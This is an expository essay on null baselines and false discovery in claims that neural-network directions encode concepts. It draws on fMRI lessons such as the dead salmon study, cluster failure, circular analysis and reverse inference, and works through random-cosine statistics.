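# Null baselines and false discovery in claims that a network direction encodes a concept

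## Directions, concepts and null distributions

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network. A network passes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for the input or for each token (a word or piece of a word) in it. The base version of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, computes 768 numbers per token at each layer, so its activation vectors are points in a 768-dimensional activation space. A direction is a vector v of length one in that space. The projection of an activation vector h on v is v·h = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + v₇₆₈h₇₆₈. This gives one number per input, which researchers often read as the strength of a concept.

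Sentiment is a convenient example because people mostly agree on whether a film review is favourable. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) reported that a single direction captures most of the sentiment in several language models, with praise at one end and complaint at the other. Other researchers have reported directions for particular emotions, for harmfulness and for the logical validity of an argument. Each report relies on a number, such as a cosine, an accuracy or a change in the network's output. How impressive that number is depends on what the same analysis returns when the direction and the concept are unrelated.

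### Three ways to obtain a direction

The simplest method averages the activation vectors of positive texts and of negative texts separately, then takes the difference, v = μ₊ − μ₋, and rescales it to length one. Tigges and colleagues did this with template reviews whose adjective was a word like "incredible" or "horrible". *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) uses the same formula but groups the inputs by the model's predicted label rather than the true one, because it studies the model's own judgement.

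Small choices in how a direction is computed can change the result a great deal. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) computed a valence direction in two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models by averaging the directions for four pleasant emotions and subtracting the average for four unpleasant ones. In the smaller model, its cosine with a direction built from labelled positive and negative tweets was only 0.08 (the cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones). The cosine rose to 0.72 after they removed the main axis along which neutral texts vary, a single component that carried 99.7% of the variance.

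A probe is a classifier trained on activation vectors. Logistic regression, the usual choice, estimates the probability that a text is positive as 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b))), and the weights w, rescaled, give the direction. A probe can give less weight to coordinates that vary for reasons unrelated to the label, which a difference of means cannot do. The two methods may still give nearly the same direction, as in the first layer of GPT-2 small, where Tigges and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.99 between the two directions.

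Both recipes start from a concept that the researcher has named. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from unlabelled activations and learns a large dictionary of directions, such that a few of them add up to approximately any given activation vector. The version in *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026), a study of a network that processes particle-collider data, computes

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)), x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

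Here x is the activation vector and x̂ its reconstruction. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest entries. Each entry of z is the activation of one latent, and the matching column of W_dec is that latent's direction. Because the encoder has its own weights, a latent's activation is not simply the projection of x onto that direction. Somebody assigns the concept afterwards, by reading the texts that activate a latent and giving the latent a name.

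### What "encodes a concept" can mean

The phrase "this direction encodes sentiment" can mean three things. The weakest claim is that sentiment can be decoded, so the projection onto the direction predicts the label on new texts. A stronger claim is selectivity, which means that the projection follows sentiment and not something that tends to accompany it, such as exclamation marks or the intensity of the writing. The strongest claim is that the network uses the direction, so its later computation depends on it when producing an output.

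Other fields make similar distinctions. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish internal states that carry information, states that hold it in a format other parts of the system could use, and states that the system does use. In their example, the retina's output carries an object's identity, but no linear decoder can read that identity until the brain has processed the output further. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) treats specificity and invariance as dimensions separate from sensitivity and functionality.

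Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, grade claims about features on six levels. The lowest level requires that some decoder do better than a guess that ignores the activations. The highest requires that an account of the feature predict the results of changes that were not used to fit it. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, warns against treating such claims as equivalent: "present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used".

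### The kinds of evidence

Tigges and colleagues offered nearly every kind of evidence that the field relies on.

- **Geometry.** They compared directions by cosine. The directions from their different methods had cosines between 0.73 and 0.99 with one another, against at most 0.02 with a random direction.
- **Decoding.** They used the projection to predict a label, and checked that it flipped when a sentence negated a sentiment word.
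- **Descriptions of activating text.** They took the tokens with the most extreme projections in a large web corpus and had GPT-4 classify them. For the probe's direction, 89% carried the expected sentiment.
- **Steering.** They added a multiple of the direction to the activations, h′ = h + cv, while the model continued a glowing review. The continuations turned negative as c became more negative.
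- **Ablation.** They removed the direction's contribution, which for a unit vector can mean h′ = h − (v·h)v. The model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews.

They also took a positive and a negative input and swapped their components along the direction. In one model, the difference-of-means direction moved the output 74% of the way to the opposite answer, and a random direction moved it 0.4%. However, the baseline for both the cosines and the swaps was a random direction, which is easy to outperform.

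Interpreting geometric evidence often also requires the effective dimension of the activations, because a layer may have thousands of coordinates while nearly all of its variance lies along a few axes. The participation ratio measures effective dimension as (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal axes. It equals the full dimension when all the variances are equal and falls towards 1 as the variance concentrates on a single axis.

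### Testing against a null distribution

A null hypothesis is a specific account of how the result could arise without the claimed link. A test statistic T is a number that measures the result, such as a probe's accuracy. The null distribution is the distribution of T when the null hypothesis is true. The p-value is the probability, under that hypothesis, of a value of T at least as large as the observed one, not the probability that the hypothesis is true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) add in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a p-value tests every assumption behind the calculation at once, so a small one does not show which of them failed. This is the main difficulty for claims about directions, since a direction can differ from its null in many ways unrelated to the concept.

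Interpretability researchers can rarely derive a null distribution on paper, so they simulate it. They make B artificial versions of the analysis in which the link is absent by construction, compute T in each, and count the number b that equal or exceed the observed value. The Monte Carlo p-value is

p = (1 + b)/(B + 1).

Adding the ones counts the real result as a member of the set. If the null hypothesis is true, the real result is one more draw, equally likely to hold any rank among the B + 1 values, so it ranks first with probability 1/(B + 1). This is also the smallest p-value the test can return, however strong the effect. With B = 20 draws, it is 1/21, or about 0.048.

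Using b/B instead of (b + 1)/(B + 1) as the p-value produces too many false positives. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, calculated the error rate for tests in genetics, and their formula also applies here. With 20 draws and a threshold of 0.05, b/B yields false positives 2/21 of the time, or 9.5%. At a threshold of 0.01 the rate is 4.8%, nearly five times the intended rate. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the corrected formula is exact when the random relabellings are all distinct and none reproduces the original labelling. When relabellings may repeat, the formula is slightly conservative.

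Probing BERT for sentiment shows how much the choice of null matters. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, trained a probe at each layer on 1,000 sentences from IMDb film reviews. Every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin. They then re-initialised BERT with random weights 20 times and trained the same probes on those untrained networks. No layer of the real BERT was statistically distinguishable from the untrained networks. An untrained network still maps different words to different vectors, so the average over a sentence retains some information about its words, and a probe can learn that "awful" goes with bad reviews. The probes' accuracy was therefore not evidence that BERT had learned to represent sentiment.

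The test also did not show that BERT had learned nothing. With 20 draws, a layer had to beat every untrained network to reach p < 0.05, and after a correction for testing a dozen layers, no result could have been significant. Effect sizes are more informative here because they measure how large a difference is, for instance the observed accuracy minus the average accuracy under the null. In BERT, the effect size rose clearly in the later layers. Conversely, *How to Use and Report on p-values* warns that a large sample can make a very small effect significant.

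One common form of effect size divides the difference by the standard deviation of the null draws. Quigley (2026), in *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry*, uses it with only 10 draws per null and looks for a gap of about three standard deviations. Ten draws cannot give a p-value below 1/11, and this rule avoids that limit. However, it depends on a standard deviation estimated from ten numbers and guarantees no particular error rate.

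Power is the probability that a test detects an effect that exists. A test with 20 draws and a threshold of 0.01 has no power. In less obvious cases, a researcher needs a positive control, a case where the effect is known to be present. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a positive control that failed in a test of whether certain directions in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open language model, lie within a "moral" subspace. The control projected known moral directions on the space that the other moral directions span. At the last token before the model's answer, they scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile of 0.557 for random directions with the activations' covariance. Because the measurement did not identify known moral directions as moral, it cannot show that another direction lies outside the moral subspace. The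 participation ratio at that token was 14.7, against 40 or more at the tokens that carry the request, so there was little room for any two directions to be far apart.

### Many tests at once

Researchers usually test more than one layer, concept or latent. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false positive in the whole set. For k independent tests, each at threshold α, the FWER is 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ if every null hypothesis is true. *When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research* gives a figure of 40% for ten tests at 0.05. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of declared findings that are false positives. *Controlling type I error rates in multi-arm clinical trials* notes that the two rates are equal when every null hypothesis is true, and that the FDR is more lenient when some are false. Researchers usually control the FDR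 with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sets the cutoff from the ranked p-values.

Corrections of this kind increase the number of draws a Monte Carlo test needs, because with n draws its p-value cannot fall below 1/(n + 1). In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared a steering direction with three families of null directions and required significance at 0.01 after Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest of three p-values by three. Their first run used 100 draws per family, so the corrected p-value could not fall below 3/101, about 0.03, and the direction could not have passed. They then used 320 draws, which lowered the minimum to 3/321, just under 0.01. For an SAE with 16,000 latents, keeping the FWER at 0.05 by dividing the threshold equally among them would take about 320,000 draws per latent.

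### What each null keeps and what it destroys

A null is useful because the properties it preserves cannot explain a difference between the real result and the null draws. Only the properties it destroys remain possible explanations.

| Null | Preserves | Destroys | Explanation that a rejection rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | The number of dimensions and the length of the direction | All structure of the activations, and the method that built the direction | Any direction would do as well |
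| Covariance-matched | The variances and correlations of the activations, and so their effective dimension | Clusters and other finer structure; the link to the labels | Any direction along which activations vary strongly would do as well |
| Label-shuffled | The network, its activations and the method | The link between inputs and concept labels | The method gives this result even with meaningless labels |
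| Rotation | All lengths, angles and distances | The alignment of directions with individual neurons | The result does not depend on the neuron axes |
| Random-network | The architecture, inputs, labels and method | Everything the network learned in training | The inputs and the architecture are enough |
| Rival concept | The trained network, the method and a real, related concept | Whatever is peculiar to the claimed concept | A related concept explains the result equally well |

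The isotropic null takes the least compute and is the easiest to reject, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to any given one. Removing a random direction can also change the activations by a different amount than removing the real one. When Khan and colleagues removed the whole space of emotion directions from the smaller Qwen model, accuracy on tweets fell by 9.3 percentage points, against 0.8 for random spaces of the same dimension. The emotion space held about six times as much of the activations' energy (their squared length). When they scaled the removal so that both changed the activations equally, removing the emotion space lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points more than removing the random ones.

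Quigley argues that a result that does not exceed a covariance-matched null could be a by-product of the variances and correlations alone. Label shuffling controls for the method used to build the direction, which a covariance-matched null does not. Eftekharizadeh tested a direction for a misleading hint in a multiple-choice question. Its effect on the model's explanation of its answer clearly exceeded that of a random direction with matched geometry, but a direction built by the same pipeline from scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect.

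Shuffled directions can still resemble the direction under test, a problem called alignment leakage. When Luo and colleagues randomly reversed the sign of each contrast pair before averaging, a quarter of the resulting directions still had a cosine above 0.5 with the original. A null built from such directions can be statistically valid but poor at distinguishing the real direction from similar ones.

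A rotation null has the narrower use of testing claims about single neurons. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two features each occupy one neuron. After a 45-degree rotation, both neurons respond to both features, but the feature directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. A rotation null cannot test a sentiment probe, because a logistic regression with the standard penalty on squared weights has the same accuracy after any rotation. Every null draw would therefore equal the observed value.

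Random networks are a suitable null for probes, as the BERT case shows, but they can be too unlike trained networks for other statistics. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares gradients and rejects the random-network null because gradients are orders of magnitude larger at a random initialization. Quigley's less drastic alternative for word embeddings is to retrain them on shuffled text, so that the model learns how frequent each word is but not which words occur together.

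Shuffling and re-initialising do not test selectivity, because they cannot rule out that the network learned a neighbouring concept. Khan and colleagues' valence direction is another sentiment example. They steered the smaller model with it and measured the shift in the model's preference for answering "positive" over "negative" on tweets. At the highest strength, the direction with its neutral-text component removed shifted the preference by 0.393. The largest shift from 50 random directions was 0.187, so the cleaned direction beat the isotropic null with p = 1/51, or about 0.02. The raw direction produced a shift of 0.112, which at least one random direction exceeded. However, a plain sentiment direction built from labelled tweets shifted the preference by 0.398, about as much as the cleaned valence direction. On this evidence, the valence direction affects sentiment judgements, but the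 results do not show that the effect is specific to emotion.

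## What brain imaging learned about false positives and reverse inference

Neuroscientists ran into these problems with brain scans years before interpretability researchers did with activation vectors. Their main instrument, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve cell activity. The scanner divides the head into voxels, roughly cube-shaped blocks of 1 to 125 cubic millimetres, and records a value for each one every two or three seconds. A single image contains 40,000 to 500,000 voxels (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009, *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*).

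In a typical experiment, a volunteer alternates between two tasks, such as reading words and looking at meaningless patterns. The researcher then runs a separate regression for each voxel to test whether its signal differed between the tasks. Early studies commonly declared a voxel active at p < 0.001 without correcting for the number of tests. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* points out that 100,000 tests at this threshold would produce up to 100 false positives.

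### The dead salmon

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues demonstrated the problem of false positives by scanning a dead salmon. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. Using standard software, they compared its signal during the photographs with its signal at rest. Of the 8,064 voxels they searched, 16 passed p < 0.001, and several of these formed a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres inside the brain cavity.

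Chance alone would produce about eight such voxels on average (8,064 × 0.001). Preprocessing averages each voxel with its neighbours, so false positives tend to occur in groups, which makes sixteen less surprising. When Bennett and colleagues repeated the comparison with either the FWER or the FDR held at 0.05, no voxels remained, and the same was true at 0.25.

The salmon was a negative control, a case where the effect cannot exist, and it exposed the error of running many tests without correcting for their number. It is not evidence against studies that make this correction, but many studies at the time did not. In the journal article that followed the poster, Bennett and colleagues counted fMRI studies from 2008 in five journals. Their figures add up to 347 of 490 studies that corrected, or 71%. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 presenters had corrected. Some researchers corrected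 one comparison and left another uncorrected, depending on how the results came out.

### A null distribution with the wrong shape

Correcting voxel by voxel guards against false positives but reduces statistical power, because each voxel has to pass a very strict threshold. Most researchers who corrected used cluster inference instead. They first kept every voxel that passed a lenient cutoff, the cluster-defining threshold, and then checked whether any group of adjoining voxels among them was larger than noise would produce. The method relies on the idea, explained in *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging*, that two neighbouring voxels are less likely to pass by chance than one.

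The method therefore requires an estimate of how large clusters get in pure noise. Two of the main software packages, SPM and FSL, calculated this using random field theory, the mathematics of smooth random surfaces. Their formula assumed that noise is equally smooth everywhere in the brain, and that the correlation between two points falls with their distance d as exp(−d²/2s²), a bell-shaped curve whose width s is estimated from the data.

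Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, tested the packages on real scans that contained no effect. They took resting-state scans of 396 healthy people, who had been given no task in the scanner, and invented timetables of activity and rest. They then drew people at random and analysed their scans as though everyone had followed the same timetable. In one version they compared two random groups from this healthy population, so any significant difference between the groups was a false positive. They ran a thousand analyses for each combination of settings, nearly two million in total, and compared the share that gave at least one significant result with the nominal rate of 5%.

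The measured false-positive rate was as high as 60% with a cluster-defining threshold of 0.01 and much closer to 5% with a threshold of 0.001. Voxel-by-voxel inference was valid and often stricter than necessary. The journal version, *Cluster failure* (2016), extended the test to three million analyses and reached the same conclusion.

Eklund and colleagues also tested an informal rule that many laboratories used instead of a correction. The rule required p < 0.001 at each voxel and a cluster of at least ten voxels, or 80 cubic millimetres. In all but one of the software tools, noise passed this rule in 50 to 90% of analyses. The salmon's cluster, at 81 cubic millimetres, was also just large enough to pass.

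The main cause was the assumed shape of the spatial correlation. On Eklund and colleagues' reference curve, with s = 5 mm, the correlation is 0.61 at a distance of 5 mm and only 0.01 at 15 mm. The correlation in real scans had a much longer tail, so distant voxels rose and fell together more than the formula predicted. Noise therefore formed bigger clusters, and cluster sizes that were common in real noise looked very unlikely under the theoretical null distribution. The problem was worst at the lenient threshold because it produces large clusters, whose size depends on correlations over long distances. Discover magazine reported that another group had seen the same long tails in 2008 in scans of a head-sized sphere of water, so brain activity cannot be the whole explanation.

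Requiring a smaller p-value does little to correct for a null distribution with the wrong shape. If the null were right, a test at 1% would produce one fifth as many false positives as a test at 5%. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, found that the 1% test produced 69% as many. The formula for the null distribution was least accurate in the extreme tail, which the strictest tests depend on.

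Critics disputed both the test and its importance. An editorial in *Cognitive Neuroscience* objected to using resting-state scans as null data. In *A defense of using resting-state fMRI as null data* (2017), Nichols, Eklund and Knutsson agreed that these scans contain a lot of structure, but argued that task scans contain the same kind of noise and that software should be able to handle it. Others suspected that people might respond consistently to the shared timetable. Eklund and colleagues gave each person a different random timetable in their 2018 paper, and the error rates did not fall.

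Flandin and Friston (2017) replied in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* that cluster inference fails only at a low threshold, and that this was already well known. Nichols did not defend the 0.01 threshold either, but wrote in the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016) that even the stricter threshold gave error rates that were almost always above 5%, though sometimes within the margin of uncertainty.

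The same blog post corrected the estimate of how many studies were affected. The journal article had implied some 40,000, and the press repeated that figure. Nichols estimated that of 40,000 papers, about 80% contained original data, 59% of those corrected for multiple tests, 79% of those used clusters, and 24% of those used a threshold of 0.01 or looser, which leaves roughly 3,500. The journal at first declined to publish a correction, saying it concerned interpretation rather than fact, but later agreed. The 2018 paper put the number of affected papers at about 2,500 out of 23,000. Nichols's figures also implied that about 13,000 papers had used no correction at all. The faulty correction could not have affected those papers, but they were open to the same false positives as the uncorrected salmon scan.

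A study's exposure depended largely on its software. Among 480 studies that Nichols tabulated, 53 of the 68 that used FSL had a threshold of 0.01 or looser, compared with 28 of the 298 that used SPM. The default threshold was 0.01 in FSL and 0.001 in SPM.

### Permutation and spin tests

A permutation test estimates the size of noise clusters from the data instead of from a formula. To compare two groups, the researcher shuffles the group labels among the people, recomputes the whole brain map and records the size of its largest cluster. Many shuffles give a null distribution of largest clusters, and a cluster in the unshuffled map that is larger than 95% of them is significant at an FWER of 5%. Each person's scan stays whole, so every null draw contains the long-range correlations and uneven smoothness of real data. In the two-group comparisons, the test's error rate was about 5%.

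The permutation test was less reliable for checking whether a single group shows an effect on average. Such a study has no group labels to shuffle, so the test reverses the sign of randomly chosen people's maps, much as Luo and colleagues reversed contrast pairs to build null steering directions. Sign reversal assumes that noise is symmetric around zero. In scans from Oulu in Finland, the signal near a large vein happened to follow the invented timetable in many people, so the noise had the same sign in the same place and produced false positives. The error rate fell to 5% only after Eklund and colleagues retrained a noise-removal program on the Oulu scans.

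Contrast pairs of texts can fail in the same way. If the positive text in each pair is also the longer one, the difference in length has the same sign in every pair, so a null that randomly flips the signs of the pair differences cancels length along with the concept. The real direction will then score above the null even if it encodes only length.

Spin tests deal with the related problem of comparing two brain maps, such as one of cortical thickness and one of gene activity. Such maps are smooth, so they contain far fewer independent values than measured points. Suppose each map has 10,000 points but only about 50 independent patches. The standard error of a correlation is roughly 1/√n, so a correlation of 0.2 is 20 standard errors from zero if n is the number of points, but only 1.4 if n is the number of patches.

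A spin test treats the surface of the brain as a sphere, rotates one map at random and recomputes its correlation with the other. Many rotations give the null distribution, and the researcher does not need to know the number of patches. Each rotated map is as smooth as the original but is no longer aligned with the other map. The test works best when a map is about equally smooth everywhere, and researchers have to handle the gap where the surface has no cortex.

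Although a spin test rotates the brain map, its counterpart in activation space is the covariance-matched null, because both keep the correlations in the data. Shuffling individual points of the map would be closer to the isotropic null. Shuffling destroys the smoothness as well as the alignment, so almost any resemblance looks significant.

### Selecting and measuring on the same data

Vul and colleagues investigated correlations that seemed too high to be true. In one study of 13 people, distress after a social rejection correlated at 0.88 with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex. In another, proneness to anxiety correlated at 0.96 with the response of a small brain region to angry speech. Measurement error should make such values rare, because

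r_observed = r_true × √(reliability_A × reliability_B),

where the reliability of a measure is its correlation with itself on repetition. Vul and colleagues put the reliability of personality scales at 0.8 at best and that of a voxel's signal at 0.7. Even a perfect relationship would then give an average observed correlation of just under 0.75.

They collected 55 articles with 274 significant correlations, many of them above that ceiling, and asked the researchers how they had obtained them. Researchers from 53 of the articles replied. In 28 of those articles, the researchers had searched for voxels whose activity correlated with the behavioural measure across people, then reported the correlation in those same voxels from the same data.

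With 13 people, a correlation must exceed about 0.80 to reach p < 0.001 in a two-sided test. A researcher who averages only the positive correlations that pass will report more than 0.80 even if the true correlation is 0.3. With 100 people, the cutoff falls to about 0.32, so the exaggeration is much smaller.

In 2009, Kriegeskorte and colleagues at the US National Institute of Mental Health described the same error, which they called circular analysis. According to Scientific American's *Lessons from a Dead Fish*, they surveyed imaging studies in well-known journals, including *Nature* and *Science*, and found biases that could distort the conclusions of almost half.

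The error also occurs without a search through thousands of voxels. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes neurons whose average firing does not change after a treatment. If the researcher splits them into low and high groups by their firing before the treatment, the low group's firing appears to rise and the high group's to fall. Neurons end up in the low group partly because their first measurement was low by chance, which is unlikely to happen again in the second.

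The replies to Vul and colleagues concerned how to interpret the circular correlations. *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009) defended whole-brain regression as a valid single step that identifies where a reliable correlation exists, and treated the plotted values as description only. This is a fair defence of the claim that some correlation exists, provided the correction for multiple tests was sound, but it does not justify the size of the correlation that readers naturally take from the plot. Nichols and Poline's *Commentary on Vul et al.* (2009) likewise objected that the criticism cast suspicion on valid tests.

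Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but mainly blamed small samples combined with strict thresholds. The example of 13 and 100 people suggests that the two explanations are compatible, because selection creates the bias, and sample size and threshold determine how large it is.

Correcting for multiple tests does not fix circularity, because it raises the threshold and so makes the surviving correlations more exaggerated. The solution is to select voxels in one part of the data and measure the effect in another. Likewise, if a researcher picks a latent because it had the largest effect on one set of texts, the effect needs to be measured on new texts, which are much easier to get than new volunteers.

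Even a careful researcher makes choices that a p-value does not account for, because a null distribution normally describes the variation within one way of analysing the data. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) had many research groups analyse the same fMRI dataset to answer the same questions, and the groups obtained different results. Méloux and colleagues count this study among those that forced neuroscience to re-examine its methods. The choice of method can matter as much when studying a language model, as it did for Khan and colleagues' valence direction.

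### Reverse inference

A result can pass every test described so far and still be misinterpreted. Most fMRI experiments manipulate a mental process and record which regions respond. Reverse inference uses activity in a region to infer a mental process. *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) gives the example of a study in rats that found more activity in the striatum when mothers suckled their pups than when they received cocaine. Because the striatum responds to rewards, the researchers concluded that suckling was more rewarding than cocaine.

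The argument would be valid if the striatum were active only during reward. Otherwise the conclusion is a matter of probability, which Poldrack calculated with Bayes' theorem. For a process C and an activation A,

P(C | A) = P(A | C) P(C) / [P(A | C) P(C) + P(A | not C) P(not C)].

P(C) is the prior, the probability assigned before seeing the scan that the process is at work. Poldrack applied the formula to Broca's area, a left frontal region that textbooks associate with language. He searched BrainMap, a database of published imaging results, for experimental comparisons that showed activation in a cube 20 mm wide in that region.

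| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Activated | 166 | 199 |
| Not activated | 703 | 2,154 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 |
| Share activated | 19.1% | 8.5% |

The region was active in 19.1% of language studies and 8.5% of other studies. The ratio of these shares, about 2.3, is the Bayes factor, the number by which activation multiplies the odds that language is involved. If the odds start even, activation raises the probability from 50% to 0.191/(0.191 + 0.085), or 69%. By a common convention, a Bayes factor below 3 is weak evidence and one above 10 is strong.

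Even prior odds also overstate how common language studies are in BrainMap, where they make up 27% of the database. With a 27% prior, the probability that a comparison activating this region involved language is 166/(166 + 199), or 45%, which is still less than half.

The Bayes factor depends on the size of the region, falling from 4.5 for a cube 4 mm wide to 1.7 for one 40 mm wide. Poldrack noted that the anatomical area researchers often equate with Broca's area has the volume of a 28 mm cube, so many inferences about it are probably weak. In slides titled *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*, he quotes a claim that a picture of the American politician Fred Thompson raised activity in the inferior frontal cortex, "a brain structure associated with empathy". Broca's area is also in the inferior frontal cortex, so the same activation could have supported a claim about language.

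Poldrack's estimate may understate how selective the region is for language. BrainMap labels whole studies by coarse categories, and volunteers may well talk silently to themselves during a task that nobody has labelled as language. Some of the 199 activations in the second column may therefore involve language.

Poldrack did not want researchers to abandon reverse inference. Poldrack (2008) argued that it is most useful as a source of hypotheses for further experiments. A good experiment can also raise the prior probability that a particular process is engaged. If a task leaves only two plausible processes, how well the activation distinguishes between them matters more than how the region responds in the rest of the literature.

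Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016) define decoding as the use of imaging data to classify mental activity. In large-scale decoding, a classifier learns from the scans of many studies and then predicts the mental process in studies it has not seen. It can use a pattern across the whole brain, which may be much more selective than any single region. Its accuracy on new studies measures how far one can trust the reverse inference.

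The remedy is partial, because the classifier can only assign labels for processes in its training data. If the labels include "reward" but not "surprise", it will mislabel brain activity produced by surprise. Its probabilities also reflect how common each process was in the training data. Poldrack and Yarkoni therefore emphasize building an ontology, an agreed list of mental processes and the relations between them.

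### The same formula for a network feature

Naming an SAE latent after the texts that activate it, and then taking its activation as a sign of the concept, is also reverse inference. Suppose that a latent fires on 80% of texts that contain a concept and on 1% of texts that do not. Its Bayes factor is 80, far better than anything Poldrack found for Broca's area. Suppose also that one text in 1,000 contains the concept. Then

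P(concept | firing) = (0.8 × 0.001) / (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.074.

In a million texts, the latent fires on 800 of the 1,000 that contain the concept and on 9,990 of the rest. About 93% of its activations are false alarms.

A researcher could easily miss this by testing on a set in which half the texts contain the concept, because there the same latent would be right 99% of the times it fires. For at least half of its firings to be correct in ordinary text, the latent would have to fire on no more than 0.08% of texts without the concept, about one in 1,250. Counting only strong activations may achieve that if the false alarms are mostly weak, but it would miss some real cases.

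The latent is still useful for deciding which texts a person should read, because its firing raises the probability of the concept from 0.1% to 7%. But a 7% probability is a poor basis for claiming that a model is thinking about the concept.

The calculation is easier to do well for a network than for a brain. Poldrack had to estimate his percentages from whatever studies had been published. An interpretability researcher can run the network on a large random sample of text and count how often the latent fires. The researcher then needs reliable labels for the concept on only a sample of the texts where the latent fires and a sample of those where it does not.

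### Where the comparison with brains breaks down

The simplest difference between brain imaging and network analysis is in measurement. A voxel's signal averages over many cells and varies between sessions, whereas a researcher can read every coordinate of an activation vector and get practically the same values by rerunning the input. Vul and colleagues' ceiling on correlations comes from unreliable measurement, so a network's activations do not lower it, although noisy human labels still do.

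A study of a language model can also use millions of texts, whereas a brain study might have 13 volunteers. The larger sample removes most of the exaggeration of effects that Yarkoni traced to small samples. However, with that much data, a researcher who compares a direction with an unrealistic null will reject the null with great confidence and learn very little.

Old findings about networks are also easier to check than old fMRI findings. Eklund and colleagues doubted that anyone could redo the problematic fMRI analyses, because few laboratories had kept and shared their data. Nichols complained that the field had spent 25 years publishing pictures of its results instead of the underlying maps. Anyone can repeat an analysis of a network with a better null years later if the model's weights are public, though outsiders depend on the company for access to closed models.

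Researchers can also create a null case by re-initialising a network, which takes seconds, whereas nobody can remove the learning from a human brain and examine it again. Méloux and colleagues named their tests on untrained networks after the salmon. The salmon's active voxels were noise, and they vanished under a correction for multiple tests. But no such correction would have removed the result from an untrained BERT, because the probes really could predict sentiment.

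The largest advantage network researchers have over neuroscientists is that they can intervene exactly. A neuroscientist who makes a reverse inference from a scan can rarely switch off the supposed process to see what changes. In a network, a researcher can set one direction to any value, leave everything else at that layer unchanged, and rerun the same input to test directly whether the direction affects the output.

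Exact control over a network does not guarantee a clear explanation of its behaviour. Méloux and colleagues describe a "hydra effect", in which removing a component that earlier tests had identified as important leaves the network's behaviour unchanged because other components produce the same result. They also cite exhaustive studies of small networks that found several incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, all of which passed the usual tests. They consider this a deeper problem than the false positives in the dead salmon study, because more data and stricter thresholds would not show which explanation is right.

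## Cosines and projections compared with random directions

The simplest claims about a direction involve only geometry, without labels or interventions. A researcher may report that two methods found nearly the same sentiment direction, or that a model's direction for refusing requests is mostly unrelated to its directions for morality. The evidence is usually a cosine, and what counts as a large cosine depends on the number of dimensions. Two random directions have a cosine above 0.5 or below −0.5 two thirds of the time in a plane, but practically never in the thousands of dimensions of a language model's layer.

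### The cosine of two random directions

Let u and v be two directions drawn independently from the isotropic null, the uniform distribution on the sphere in d dimensions. This distribution is unchanged by rotation, so we can rotate the sphere until v points along the first axis without changing the distribution of u. The cosine u·v is then u₁, the first coordinate of u. Its distribution is symmetric about 0, so its mean is 0. The squares of u's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same mean, so each has mean 1/d. The cosine therefore has variance 1/d and standard deviation 1/√d.

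Activation vectors in the open model OLMo-3-7B have 4,096 coordinates, so the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives the exact distribution of the angle between random directions and shows that it is already close to normal in five dimensions. About 99.7% of random cosines therefore lie within three standard deviations of zero, or between −0.047 and 0.047. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses three standard deviations as its threshold for significance.

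This threshold suits a single comparison that the researcher chose in advance. A researcher might instead compare a sentiment direction with all 32,768 latents of an SAE and report the closest match. If the latents were random directions, about 88 would pass the threshold. The largest of n random cosines is roughly √(2 ln n / d), which here is √(20.8/4,096), or about 0.07. This formula slightly overestimates the typical maximum, which is nearer 0.065. A best match of 0.07 is therefore no better than chance, even though it is more than four standard deviations from zero. But searching a million latents would raise the maximum only to about 0.08, so a best match of 0.3 needs some other explanation.

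Finding the most similar pair within the same dictionary takes about 537 million comparisons. With that many comparisons, the largest cosine between random directions would be about 0.09, according to the limit law that Cai and colleagues derived for this case.

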